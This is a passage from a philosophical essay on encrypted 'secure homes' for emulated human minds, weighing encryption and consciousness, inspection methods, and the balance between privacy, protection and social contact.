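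The argument depends mostly on its third step, which jessicata supports by imagining a company that encrypts its emulated workers, runs them for a day and decrypts what they produced. Their work might include essays about consciousness. It would be odd if encrypting the workers left their work exactly the same but meant that no one experienced doing it.

Vanessa Kosoy rejects this step in a comment under Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. In Kosoy's theory, a person's mind is running only if, judged by what that person knows, different choices by them would have changed physical history. An encrypted person can't predict how their choices would change the encrypted data, which look random to them. Kosoy infers that they experience nothing, unless perhaps they know the key. This has the strange consequence that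 telling them the key, a long number, might make them conscious. The comment is an informal sketch of a longer theory.

A secure home doesn't depend on the fourth and fifth steps, because its key isn't lost. In Christiano's design, the obfuscated controller holds the key on the same machine as Ana and uses it to send her messages out in a form their recipients can read. Ana knows how writing to her sister affects the world, so her home may satisfy Kosoy's condition.

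#### The trilemma

If an encrypted mind has experiences and the cipher is secure, no physically possible computer could work out those experiences from the state of the machine in a reasonable time. jessicata sees three ways to make sense of this:

- Experience outruns reality, so that even someone who knew everything real couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted person feels.
- Reality has more computing power than physics does, as it might if our universe were running on a stronger computer.
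- Reality contains information that physics leaves out, such as high-level facts about minds.

jessicata finds the first option the least intuitive and thinks that either of the others would make strict physicalism false. A commenter, J Bostock, finds the first the most natural, and sees no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. Bostock's reply seems sufficient. A huge number has definite prime factors even if nobody could ever find them, and Ana's feelings could likewise depend entirely on the machine's physical state while remaining impossible to read from it.

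All three options accept that Ana has experiences, so a designer doesn't need to choose between them. But the problem behind them means her doctor couldn't tell whether she was in pain, even from a perfect scan of the host's computer.

### Two minds in one computation

Wegloop and Vach use homomorphic encryption to reach the opposite conclusion in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*. They assume that a program which behaves exactly like a person also has that person's experiences, then try to derive a contradiction.

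Their encryption scheme is very simple. To encrypt a bit x, which is 0 or 1, pick a prime number p as the key and any non-zero whole number q, and compute

c = x + pq

The key holder decrypts an encrypted number c by dividing it by the key p and taking the remainder. The number 10 decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5. The numbers 6, 15 and 16 cover the other three combinations. One encrypted file can therefore hold any two messages of the same length, and the key determines which one comes out.

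Calculations work correctly for both messages. Multiplying two encrypted bits gives their logical AND, which is 1 only if both are 1. For example, 10 × 16 = 160. Under the key 3, 10 and 16 both stand for 1, and 160 leaves a remainder of 1, as it should. Under the key 5, they stand for 0 and 1, and 160 correctly leaves a remainder of 0.

One message could be a video of somebody asking your name, and the other a video of a cat playing with yarn. The computer runs the simulated person once, on a single encrypted file. One key reveals the person's response to the question, and the other reveals their response to the cat. The starting assumption implies that this one run produced both the experience of hearing the question and the very different experience of watching the cat. Wegloop and Vach call this a contradiction and conclude that nobody can simulate a particular person's experience.

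One reply is that the run produces two experiences because it contains two computations. Each encrypted number has to distinguish four combinations of bits, so the machine stores and processes both histories. Wegloop and Vach anticipate this reply and argue that it proves too much. If a process creates every experience that someone could read into it, then a shaken box of sand creates experiences too. With enough grains, someone can nearly always pick out some whose positions encode the input now and the output a moment later.

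But the sand is a poor comparison. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) requires a system to follow the steps of a computation for every relevant input, not just on one run that an observer matched up afterwards. Given a new pair of videos, the encrypted computer would still produce two correct responses, whereas an observer would have to select new grains of sand every time.

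For consciousness, Kanai and Ma also require that the states be the system's own, meaning that they affect how it responds when someone disturbs it. The toy scheme plausibly meets this condition. Adding 5 to the number 10 gives 15, which changes the bit under the key 3 but not the bit under the key 5. Someone could therefore interfere with one simulated person without affecting the other. A critic could still object that only an outsider with the keys would divide the numbers up in this way.

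The ambiguity also probably wouldn't arise in a secure home. Wegloop and Vach concede that their scheme isn't necessarily secure. A commenter in the 2014 thread noted that the secure schemes then known needed a matching public key to keep a long computation going, which ties the machine's work to one particular key. If the machine could continue indefinitely without one, the commenter added, a small computation on arbitrary data might contain a separate valid history for every possible key, which seems unlikely.

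Wegloop and Vach's argument is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks outward behaviour alone settles what a mind feels, but it gives little reason to think encryption would change Ana's experience. They don't claim that simulations feel nothing, and suggest it may sometimes be best to treat a simulation as if it felt what it appears to feel.

### What each answer means for a secure home

| If encryption ... | Sealing the home ... | Is a cut-off home solitary confinement? | Would Ana's reports reveal how she feels? |
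|---|---|---|---|
| leaves her experience as it was | protects her | Yes | Yes, as well as they did before |
| ends her experience | leaves nobody to protect until someone decrypts her | No, because nobody is there | No, but they would sound the same |
| changes her experience unpredictably | protects someone whose feelings nobody knows | Unknown | No |
| adds a second stream of experience | protects her, and may create a stranger | Yes, at least for her | Yes, but not how the stranger feels |

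An inspector should assume that Ana feels what she seems to feel. If that's wrong, the inspector has wasted some time, but an inspector who wrongly assumed she felt nothing would abandon someone who was suffering. Someone deciding whether to move in has more reason to hesitate, because if encryption ended experience, sealing the only copy of yourself would amount to dying. A trial stay wouldn't settle the question, because Ana would come out remembering the garden whether or not she had experienced it.

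Aaronson also raised the possibility, in his talk, which he described as entertainment, that a conscious system has to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into records that nobody can undo, in a way that no clean digital copy can capture. If so, even an unencrypted emulation might not be conscious.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The philosophers Saad and Bradley proposed a general strategy for avoiding suffering in digital minds, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent. It suits brain emulation better than other kinds of AI.

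Access means finding out what a digital mind's experiences are like. Saad and Bradley would allow an advanced system only if a gradual series of possible systems connects it to a normally functioning human. Each change in the series must preserve the fine-grained organisation that determines behaviour and replace no more than a tenth of the system. The series has to be physically possible, but nobody has to build it.

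Their reason is David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Suppose a woman looking at a red apple has her neurons gradually replaced, as in Karnofsky's thought experiment, and the fully electronic version would see green. The colour she sees must then change noticeably between two neighbouring stages, and an engineer could switch her back and forth between them. The colour would change with each switch, yet she would go on saying that nothing had changed, because her functional organisation would stay the same. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss this. They conclude that the electronic version, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like the original woman's.

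The second step is to monitor the system for functional signs of suffering, including its reports, its behaviour and patterns that neuroscience has linked to suffering in humans. The third is to prevent the states that produce these signs, by shielding the system from distressing events or changing how it processes them. Removing its capacity for pain isn't allowed, since the result might no longer be connected to a normal human.

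Encryption probably leaves the access step intact. An engineer could start with an ordinary emulation and encrypt a tenth of it at a time, translating signals wherever the two parts meet and slowing the unencrypted part to match the encrypted one. If Ana's experience changed dramatically during this process, the engineer could make it flip back and forth without her noticing. This extension of the argument supports jessicata's third step, although it too assumes that Ana's experience doesn't vanish.

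Someone outside without a key can't monitor Ana's reactions or even tell whether her brain state is similar to yesterday's. Prevention from outside fails too, because the controller rejects any state that someone has altered. Monitoring and prevention both have to happen inside the home, with software that Ana accepted before she moved in or installs later.

Ana's cooperation also matters for its own sake. A system that prevented all suffering would stop her from grieving for her parents, and Saad and Bradley acknowledge that their strategy might need adjusting to respect autonomy. She might let the home detect prolonged distress but limit its response to calling a friend.

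### Private interviews

The simplest check is to ask Ana. Rule 84 of the Nelson Mandela Rules lets prison inspectors arrive unannounced and hold fully confidential interviews with prisoners they choose. An inspector could interview Ana in much the same way over an encrypted call, once her home has verified the inspector's key.

The host can't hear the call or forge Ana's side of it, but it may be able to choose which version of Ana answers. Suppose it saved her on Monday, then cut her off and threatened her for a month. When the inspector calls, the host restores Monday's Ana, who truthfully says that all is well. A single timeline prevents this. Without one, the inspector should at least ask the home to sign its current step number, and be suspicious if the number is lower than at the last visit. This check wouldn't expose a host that saved its copy just after that visit.

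Ana may also lie because she is afraid. If the host has threatened to cut her off for complaining, it can guess that she complained when the inspector takes action, even if it couldn't hear the interview. Interviewing everyone in the building makes it harder to guess who complained. That isn't possible when a captive is the host's only occupant, so the inspector should act on what she says only with her agreement. In a sealed community, a neighbour who controls the shared software might be listening to the interview without the host's help.

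Like legal reviews, visits have to follow subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, a weekly interview comes round once every 19 subjective years.

### Signed reports from the home

A home could measure its occupant's distress and send an inspector a signed summary every subjective week. The host can't change the summary without invalidating the signature. But the host could resend an old report that showed little distress, so each report should include a random number that the inspector has just supplied.

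The signature proves which home sent the report, but not that the report is true. Ana controls the home and perhaps her own mood, so under threat she could make herself cheerful for an hour or alter the software that takes the measurements. Putting the reporting program beyond her control would stop her from rewriting it, but she could still learn what it measures.

Even a measurement that nobody has falsified will raise many false alarms. Suppose inspectors receive reports from 10,000 homes, and 100 of the occupants are in serious distress. If the measure is right 95% of the time for both distressed and contented people, it will flag 95 of the 100 and also 495 of the other 9,900, so about five alarms in six will be false. An alarm from Ana's home is therefore a good reason to call her, but weak grounds for forcing her home open.

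### Proofs that reveal almost nothing

Cryptographers can prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks a person who claims to see the colours whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours will always be right, but someone guessing has only about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After enough correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the balls differ in colour, but he hasn't learned which is red.

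To apply this to Ana, let S be the state of her mind, r a random number, and D a program that scores distress. The home publishes a fingerprint

F = hash(S, r)

and proves that it knows some S and r that produce F and for which D(S) is below an agreed limit. The inspector learns nothing else about S. If the inspector saw trustworthy people seal the home and knows its public key, an ordinary signature from the controller would do the same job with far less computing. Neither method can show that D really measures suffering.

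Such a proof is more convincing when the claim is simpler, for example that Ana is running. Suppose her home takes 1,000 steps per subjective second, and signs its step count along with the inspector's random number at noon on two consecutive days. If the count has risen by 864,000, she has lived 864 subjective seconds in a day of 86,400 seconds, so her average speed was a hundredth of normal. The host could still have stopped her for 23 hours and run her at about a quarter of normal speed for the last one. More frequent checks would limit how long such a pause could go unnoticed.

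Inspectors can test whether Ana's mail reaches her home by sending messages that look just like letters from friends and asking the home for signed receipts. If the host secretly blocks a tenth of her mail at random, the chance that 30 test messages all get through is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A host that blocks only her sister's letters is much more likely to escape detection, so some of the tests should come from her sister's address. A receipt shows that the home accepted a letter, but Ana may never have read it.

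None of these proofs can show that the host isn't also running another copy. The host could keep one Ana in excellent conditions for the inspectors while mistreating an unprotected copy restored from an old backup.

### A monitor who lives inside

Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector who is also a digital mind. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. The inspection would reveal much more about hidden victims than an interview with Ana, and little about her private life.

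Whoever builds the home has to provide for such an inspector before sealing it. Aaronson describes a case from the physicist Daniel Gottesman that shows why. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but can't decrypt them. She uploads her mind, encrypts it with the same public key and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. If encrypted minds have experiences, the simulated Alice now knows what the emails say. But she can't tell anyone outside, because extracting the answer would be as hard as breaking the cipher. An inspector who entered Ana's home in this way would have the same problem unless the controller had instructions to release a report.

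With homomorphic encryption alone, a host with the public key could use the same trick to put a tormentor in with Ana, though it couldn't watch the result. The signatures in Christiano's controller would prevent this, but they would also keep out any inspector she hadn't agreed to admit.

The report should be short and arrive at fixed times, since a dishonest inspector could use it to smuggle out secrets. A report with four possible answers, such as "all well", "distress", "abuse" and "unable to tell", carries up to two bits, so one report a month could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 64 months. The inspector's own welfare matters too, especially if it has to witness abuse and then lose the memory.

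An abusive occupant could deceive an inspector by pausing her victims before a visit, or by editing their memories so that they say they are happy. The inspector therefore needs records, which the occupant can't alter, of everything that has run in the home since its last visit. She could also lock a victim in a sealed home inside her own, where even an inspector with full access to her computer couldn't read the victim's mind. From outside, the victim would look the same as a guest who wanted privacy. Requiring every inner home to have its own line to an inspector would help. Measuring how much computing the home uses might reveal an extra person, but a victim running at a thousandth of normal speed would use very little and would still live through almost nine hours of abuse a year.

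| Check | What outsiders learn | What a hostile host could fake or block | What a coerced or abusive occupant could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interview | What Ana chooses to tell them | It could block the call, or present an earlier Ana if it can rewind her | Contentment, or the absence of victims |
| Signed report | A summary of her condition | It could withhold reports, or resend old ones that contain no fresh random number | Her mood, or the measurement itself if she controls the software |
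| Proof of running and receiving | Her average speed, and whether test messages arrive | It could stop her between checks, favour messages that look like tests, or hide other copies | Little about her speed; she could accept letters and ignore them |
| Monitor inside the home | Whether it found distress or abuse | It could withhold the report or refuse to run the monitor | Victims' testimony, unless the monitor has records she can't edit; she could also hide them in an inner home |

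### When no report arrives

A hostile host can defeat all these checks by sending nothing. It may blame a network fault, sometimes truthfully. Inspectors should set a deadline in advance that allows for Ana's speed and any pause she has planned, and treat silence past that deadline as a reason to investigate the host.

Having the home unlock itself when the inspectors stop receiving its reports would be dangerous, even though it would let rescuers reach an occupant who had gone quiet. The host could trigger the unlocking by blocking the reports, and would be the first to get in.

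## Weighing privacy, protection and contact

People who design or judge secure homes will disagree about how much contact to give up for protection, partly because they have different views of what matters most.

### Safety from the worst abuse

The argument for putting safety first rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. A torturer's human victim eventually dies, but a host with an unprotected copy of Ana could torture a thousand copies of her for a century. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, mentions the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with other interests, and adds that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. The ethical argument doesn't depend on that belief, because a tortured copy would suffer whether or not it is really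 Ana.

Some losses are also easier to reverse than others. Ana's friends may find her again after losing touch for a year, but if a thief gets a readable copy of her, nobody can ever be sure that every copy has been deleted. Ana can pause herself to avoid loneliness, but she couldn't escape pain that way if her host controlled her.

This is convincing when a hostile host already has her. It works less well as a general rule. Let p be the chance that someone abuses Ana if she spends a month unprotected, and q the chance if she spends it alone in a sealed home. If H measures how bad the abuse would be, and L how bad the month alone would be, the rule seals her in whenever

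(p − q)H > L

Suppose a month of torture is 200 times as bad as a month alone. If the abuse would last a month, sealing her in for a month is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point. But if a thief would torture 1,000 copies for 100 years, that would be 240 million times as bad as her month alone, so lowering the risk by one in 240 million is enough. Almost any emulated person might face a risk that large, so the rule could keep nearly everyone alone permanently.

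A defender can reply that nobody should act on such tiny, guessed probabilities. That seems right, but then safety comes first only when there is good evidence of a grave threat. The formula also leaves out the connected home, which might lower the risk nearly as much without making the person spend the month alone.

### Contact as a basic right

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, defends a right to minimally supportive contact with other people. She calls this right basic because people need such contact to enjoy their other rights. Someone whose mind has broken down in isolation can't make much use of a vote or a fair trial. She also calls it secure because people don't have to earn it and don't lose it by behaving badly.

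A court might want to isolate someone who used their own copies to commit crimes. Brownlee accepts that a community may suspend normal relations with a wrongdoer, but thinks the contact that remains should focus on making amends. On this view, the court may restrict whom the offender meets but may not cut off all contact.

The right allows solitude, which nuns, explorers and astronauts can reasonably choose. The abstract of the published article, reproduced in the Diversity Reading List, defines deprivation as a lack of opportunities for contact, so an occupant who ignores a working telephone isn't deprived. But Brownlee also cites the political philosopher Brian Barry's warning that withdrawing from a hostile society may be little different from being excluded by it. Ana's retreat from a hostile host closely fits that description.

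Brownlee ranks contact highly, but she also counts brutal company as a form of deprivation, so her argument doesn't require Ana to open her door. She compares putting a prisoner in a cell with a deranged inmate to giving a starving person contaminated water. Yet she also reports that many people in solitary confinement say any companion would be better than none. A designer should therefore expect a lonely occupant to be tempted to let the host in, even when she is hiding from the host.

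Critics say such a right would burden other people, since nobody can be ordered to be Ana's friend. Brownlee answers that the duty to provide contact falls on particular people or institutions, while everyone else has a duty to care whether they do it. If they fail, the duty passes to others who are well placed to help. For Ana, those might be a court, a network operator or her sister. They may be unable to reach a stolen copy, but the right still gives them a reason to prepare before a theft.

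In the article, Brownlee ranks this right second only to survival. Brownlee (2020) later ranked core social needs above civil, political and economic ones in *Being Sure of Each Other*. Freedom from torture is usually classed as a civil right, but the comparison with contaminated water suggests that this ranking doesn't put company above it, because company that comes with torture doesn't meet the social need.

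The book also defends a right to the resources to sustain other people. A host who blocks Ana's calls therefore takes away her and her sister's chance to look after each other. Couto asks in *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships* what social rights ultimately protect, and one possible answer is basic social interaction. A kind technician who called every day could provide that, but would be a poor substitute for the people Ana loves.

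### Privacy as a condition of relationships

James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people need privacy to have different kinds of relationships. He defined privacy as "the ability to control who has access to us and to information about ..." (quoted in Malloggi, 2017). Ana might tell her sister about her marriage and her doctor about her sleep, but tell her employer about neither. If all three could hear everything she said, she would have to behave with each as she would in front of the others, and her relationships would become more alike.

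This is a reason to protect her calls as well as her home. It also means privacy loses much of its value in a cut-off home, where she has nobody to confide in. Other philosophers base privacy on human dignity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their view, a host who read the mind of a completely isolated person would still wrong her.

*Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* (2009) recounts that Rachels was replying to two other philosophers in the same issue of a journal. One of them, Judith Jarvis Thomson, had observed that nobody seemed to have a very clear idea of what the right to privacy is. She thought it was a cluster of other rights, such as rights over one's body and property. Even if she was right, the host could not defend reading Ana's mind, because doing so would violate Ana's rights over her own person.

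A more serious objection, from the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that privacy can cover up abuse. An occupant who torments other minds inside her home is an extreme example. Rachels's argument supports keeping Ana's friendships private, but it doesn't entitle her to hide everything her computer runs, so it is compatible with an inspection that looks for victims and ignores her conversations.

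#### Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects both privacy and contact, since it covers private and family life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights regards permanent video surveillance of a prisoner as a serious interference with private life. In *Gorlov and Others v. Russia* (2019), the Court objected to a law that let prisons film any inmate day and night, indefinitely and without periodic review. The Court also regards systematically recording prison visits for reasons other than security as an interference.

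Article 8 also includes a right to approach other people and form relationships with them, as Völkerrechtsblog explains in a post about a planned Danish law on prisoners' contacts. States have more freedom to restrict prisoners' new relationships than their existing ones. Applied to an imposed home, this distinction would protect Ana's calls to her sister more strongly than her wish to meet strangers.

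A state may interfere with these rights if the law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate, for instance to prevent crime or protect someone else's rights. But a safety risk doesn't automatically justify interference. In *Jansen v. Norway*, the authorities had denied a mother contact with her child in foster care because the father might abduct the child. *Other family relationships*, a chapter from the Court's guide to Article 8, reports that the Court found a violation because the need to protect the child should not have prevailed over proper consideration of the mother's contact rights.

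A family that blocked all of Ana's calls because a thief might trace one would make a similar mistake. But Article 8 is written for public authorities, so it would apply more directly to a court that imposed a home than to a family or a thief.

### Institutions instead of fortification

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulated people depends mainly on designing good institutions. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, which says that one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case. People become less vulnerable if they have more independent suppliers, if the thing they need matters less, or if rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse.

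By this definition, a sealed home makes Ana much less vulnerable to having her mind read or altered. But if one host carries all her messages, she remains extremely vulnerable to losing contact with her friends, and a second, independent connection would help her more than stronger encryption.

In the thought experiment behind Chomanski's main argument, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. If a man called Balthasar accepts the offer, he will have a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks it is morally permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can give Balthasar selfish reasons to behave well. Scientists who create emulated people would be in his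 position.

Sandberg suggested protecting emulated people through privacy laws, ownership of their hardware and perhaps encryption. Chomanski objects that ordinary people would have to introduce and enforce these protections, which are meant to restrain the same kind of people. He is also sceptical of regulators. Several studies have found that child protection investigations have no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little evidence on how well research ethics boards protect their subjects.

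Chomanski therefore suggests letting emulated people pay competing protection agencies out of their earnings and switch agencies if they are unhappy. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign contracts with an agency before their brains were scanned. He presents these ideas as sketches and leaves the choice of institutions open, though he is more optimistic about competition than about a single central authority.

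His objection is stronger against law than against cryptography. Trustworthy people have to seal the home, but after that a host's greed can't weaken the cipher. Competition can also fail, because someone who earns little can't buy much protection and a captive can't change agencies at all. Leaving a host is also riskier for an emulated person than for an ordinary customer, because the old host may keep a copy. Encryption would make that copy useless to the host, so Ana could leave more safely if she had both competing hosts and a sealed file.

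### What protective custody teaches

Prisons already isolate people for their own safety, which is the closest existing practice to imposing a home on Ana for her own good. According to Shalev, Belgium allows this for up to 30 days. Slovenia can place a prisoner whom others have threatened under a high-security regime for a month at a time, with no limit on renewals. Israel allows six months, which a court can renew indefinitely. Austria sets no maximum, but its rule is for prisoners at high risk of self-harm or suicide and for those who might escape or threaten security.

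Contact matters as well as the time limit. Isolated prisoners in Israel can telephone for an hour a day, and their families can visit for half an hour a week if the prison is satisfied about behaviour and safety. The Austrian regime allows no visits or calls, even though it isn't meant as a punishment. A long stay with a daily telephone call may well be easier to bear than a much shorter stay without one.

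Renewable limits also protect people only if somebody scrutinizes each renewal. A threatened prisoner can't end the threat by behaving well. If the prison does nothing about the people making it, the reason for isolating the victim will still be there next month. Anyone who imposes a home on Ana should therefore have to report whether the danger still exists and what they have done to remove it.

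#### Asking for safety and getting isolation

The European Court of Human Rights case *X v. Turkey* (2012) concerned a gay man awaiting trial for non-violent offences. Other prisoners had intimidated him, so he asked to move to a shared cell with other gay prisoners or to a suitable block. The prison put him alone in a dirty, poorly lit cell of about seven square metres, used for disciplinary isolation and for people accused of rape or child abuse. He had no outdoor exercise and left the cell only to see his lawyer or attend hearings, about once a month. This lasted eight months and 18 days, not counting time in hospital and three months with a cellmate.

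The government said he had asked for an individual cell, but the Court found that he had asked for safer company. It accepted that the fear of violence had some basis, but held that this could not justify cutting him off completely from the other prisoners. The judge who heard his appeals had not examined whether the isolation suited the danger. The Court unanimously found inhuman and degrading treatment. By six votes to one, it also found discrimination, because it thought his sexual orientation was the main reason for the isolation. The dissenting judge agreed about the conditions but believed the prison had been trying to protect him.

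Even on the dissenter's kinder view of the prison, good intentions did not excuse the treatment. If Ana asks her family for protection, they shouldn't assume she wants to be alone.

#### Where the comparison fails

In a prison, contact with other people often brings both company and danger. A secure home can let Ana, an emulated person, talk with her sister without giving anyone access to Ana's code. A caller might still manipulate her, but that is a reason to check who is calling rather than to block every call. Protection is therefore a weaker excuse for families and courts to isolate her than it is for prisons to isolate prisoners.

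However, they may have a stronger reason to seal the home. A prisoner who leaves protective custody too early may be beaten or killed, which is terrible but finite. A thief who copies an unprotected Ana could do far worse, and nobody could undo the theft.

Families could also protect an emulated person by pausing her. This would spare her the loneliness of protective custody, but it would cut her off from everyone just as completely, and she couldn't object while it lasted. Anyone who pauses her against her will needs at least as good a justification as someone who isolates her.

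Protective custody offers little guidance about a cut-off home. A prison has duties to its inmates and could move the attacker instead of the victim, but a hostile host is the attacker. In such a home, Ana is more like a kidnapping victim who has locked herself in one room of the kidnapper's house.

### Emma and the imposed home

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) examine a home imposed on its occupant for other people's safety. In their story, a company in 2080 builds Emma, an emulated person based on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company keeps her in sealed virtual environments and reshapes her goals until it considers her safe to release. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, and argue that advanced AI systems could suffer similar wrongs if they have moral interests.

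One of these is wrongful confinement. Emma, who has done nothing wrong, learns that she is confined and says she would prefer to leave. The company might give her plenty of freedom inside her virtual world, but Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom the prison allows. By the same reasoning, Ana's family couldn't answer her complaint by giving her a bigger garden.

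That goes too far as a rule for every kind of detention. The European Convention allows states to detain people to stop an infectious disease from spreading, and those people are innocent too. But quarantine should end when the danger of infection does, and the authorities didn't make the patient ill. Emma's creators knew she might be dangerous and built her anyway. Bradley and Saad argue that the company can hardly call destroying copies of her self-defence, because it created the danger.

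The company also wrongs Emma by constantly watching her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge. Bradley and Saad compare this to life under an extreme totalitarian regime. A family that sealed Ana in but kept a key that let them read her mind would be doing something similar, even if they used it only to check that she was well.

#### Offsetting, lesser evils and consent

The company could say that Emma's life is good overall, or it could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt companies would pay for this, since most people prefer cheap meat to meat from well-treated animals. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. A benefit to one person also can't make up for harm to another. If Ana's family kept one copy of her isolated as a reserve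 and gave a second copy a wonderful life, the first copy would still have a complaint.

The company might also argue that the alternative would be worse, because a less scrupulous competitor would get there first or an unsafe Emma could endanger humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that people have justified many atrocities by claiming to protect their own group, so such claims deserve suspicion. The argument about competitors is also self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it makes the race more dangerous for the others.

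This reply is weaker against a family protecting Ana from theft, because she bears the burden and also gets the benefit, like a patient having a painful operation. A court that isolates her to protect strangers is much more like Emma's company, and should have to meet a higher standard.

If the company tried to get Emma's consent, it would have to start shaping her mind before she could agree to it, and it couldn't inform her properly while deceiving her about her situation. Bradley and Saad add that consent needs stronger evidence when a procedure mainly benefits somebody else, as with donating a kidney to a stranger. Emma also changes so much during the process that her agreement at one stage is little evidence that she would agree at the next.

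Bradley and Saad place the burden of justifying such treatment on the company, and think it would remain there even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma had human-like moral interests. They don't claim that nothing could ever justify the treatment.

### Editing away the need for company

If Ana no longer needed company, being cut off might not harm her. Brownlee's theory seems to allow this, because Brownlee bases the right on a person's interest in contact and says the right might lapse if that interest disappeared. Someone could therefore try to make an imposed home acceptable by removing Ana's loneliness instead of giving her a telephone.

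But someone who no longer wants company can still benefit from it, just as someone who takes a drug that removes hunger still needs food. Brownlee thinks contact is good in itself and also helps people keep their abilities. An edited Ana could therefore lose a great deal without minding, and her sister would still miss her.

It would also matter who did the editing. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft from a paper by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and collect data, and it dies happy. Bradley and Saad consider the example ethically doubtful, especially if the mission is trivial or the makers never let the craft reconsider its values. Ana's case would be worse, because she already has her own values and people she loves. Someone who was supposed to protect her would be damaging her by removing her need for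 those people.

Ana might reasonably want to dull her own loneliness during captivity, as people take painkillers. A cautious rule would allow this if she had asked for it while free, it wore off by itself, and it didn't erase her attachment to particular people. Pausing her would usually be better because it changes nothing about her. Even when she chooses the edit, nobody else should treat it as a reason to leave her alone for longer.

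### Whether earlier consent binds the later person

Before her brain is scanned, Ana might sign a document letting her family seal up her emulation in an emergency. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* noted that a faithful emulation of someone keen on being emulated would, by definition, still be keen. The newly emulated Ana should likewise remember why she signed and still agree with her reasons.

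After ten subjective years alone, the emulated Ana might no longer agree with what she signed, since she knew about loneliness only in theory at the time. Some philosophers doubt that an emulation is the same person as the original. If they are right, the biological Ana made the decision for somebody else, more like a parent deciding for a child than a patient deciding for herself. Copies raise the same problem, because each one remembers signing but only one may have to live with the result.

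Binding yourself in advance can make sense, as when people ask friends to take their car keys before a party. An emulated person's right to cancel such a commitment instantly would also help anyone who could manipulate her, as a standing instruction would.

A reasonable compromise is to let an emulated person's earlier consent authorise the start of her confinement and a short delay before release, but not override her later wishes indefinitely. If she understands the danger and asks to leave, someone independent should check that nobody is manipulating her, then let her go unless something else justifies holding her. The delay should last at most a few subjective days. Her consent should also expire unless she renews it at regular subjective intervals, with friends to advise her and a real option to refuse.

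A biological adult is usually free to take risks with her own life. Ana's decision could also endanger other people, because a thief might make copies of her who would suffer separately. That gives her family a reason to insist on encrypting her file, but not to stop her from seeing her friends.

### Five questions in order

None of the four positions covers every case by itself, but a judge or designer can combine them by asking these questions:

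1. Who chose the home? If the occupant chose it, find out what the alternatives were. If somebody else did, that person has to justify it.
2. Can the occupant leave or pause? If they freely chose the home and can still leave for somewhere safe, with people they know, the home is acceptable and there is no need to go further. Being able to pause reduces the harm but doesn't count as being able to leave.
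3. What contact remains? Count only private, dependable contact, at a speed both sides can manage, with people who matter to the occupant. If there is none, treat the home as an emergency measure with an end date.
4. How likely and how grave is the threat? Look for evidence, such as an attempted theft or a stolen key. The fact that someone can imagine a disaster is not enough.
5. Would a less isolating protection do? If so, use it. If not, set a date for asking all five questions again.

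The weighing has to start with what the occupant would lose, then turn to the threat, and then to the alternatives. If the threat came first and was frightening enough, people would decide before asking what the occupant would lose. The threat has to come before the alternatives because nobody can judge whether a milder protection is good enough without knowing what it must protect against.

When the host is hostile, each question has to be asked separately about what Ana should do and what the host may do, because the answers can differ.

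#### A connected home

Suppose Ana could live with a trustworthy host but prefers a sealed home where she can make good calls at ordinary speed. She chose it and can leave, so the procedure ends at the second question. If every other host she could find were hostile, her choice would be less free and the remaining questions would matter. She would still have her friends, so the home would probably be justified, but someone should be trying to find her a better host.

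#### A cut-off home

Ana chose the home, but the host imposed her isolation. She can pause but not leave, has no contact with anyone, and is already under the control of the person who threatens her. Opening the door would expose her to him, so she should stay sealed in and probably pause. The host must restore her contact or hand her over to someone who will. He can't justify the isolation as protection, because he is the danger. Anyone else who can reach her has a duty to help.

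#### An imposed home

Suppose Ana's family seals her in a secure home after a thief tries to steal her file. They chose the home, so they have to justify it. The attempted theft is evidence of a threat, but it doesn't justify stopping her from talking to her sister. If she can talk to her sister on a private line, the home may be acceptable while the threat lasts, provided that someone independent reviews it and the family looks for a safe way to let her out.

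If there is no line, the family may isolate her only for as long as it takes to set one up, and never for more than the limit of 15 subjective days. If they can move her to a safer host in an afternoon, even one day alone is too long. The same limit applies to a court dealing with an offender. If unsupervised calls would help the offender commit more crimes, the court could allow supervised ones.

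#### A connected home that runs 10,000 times slower

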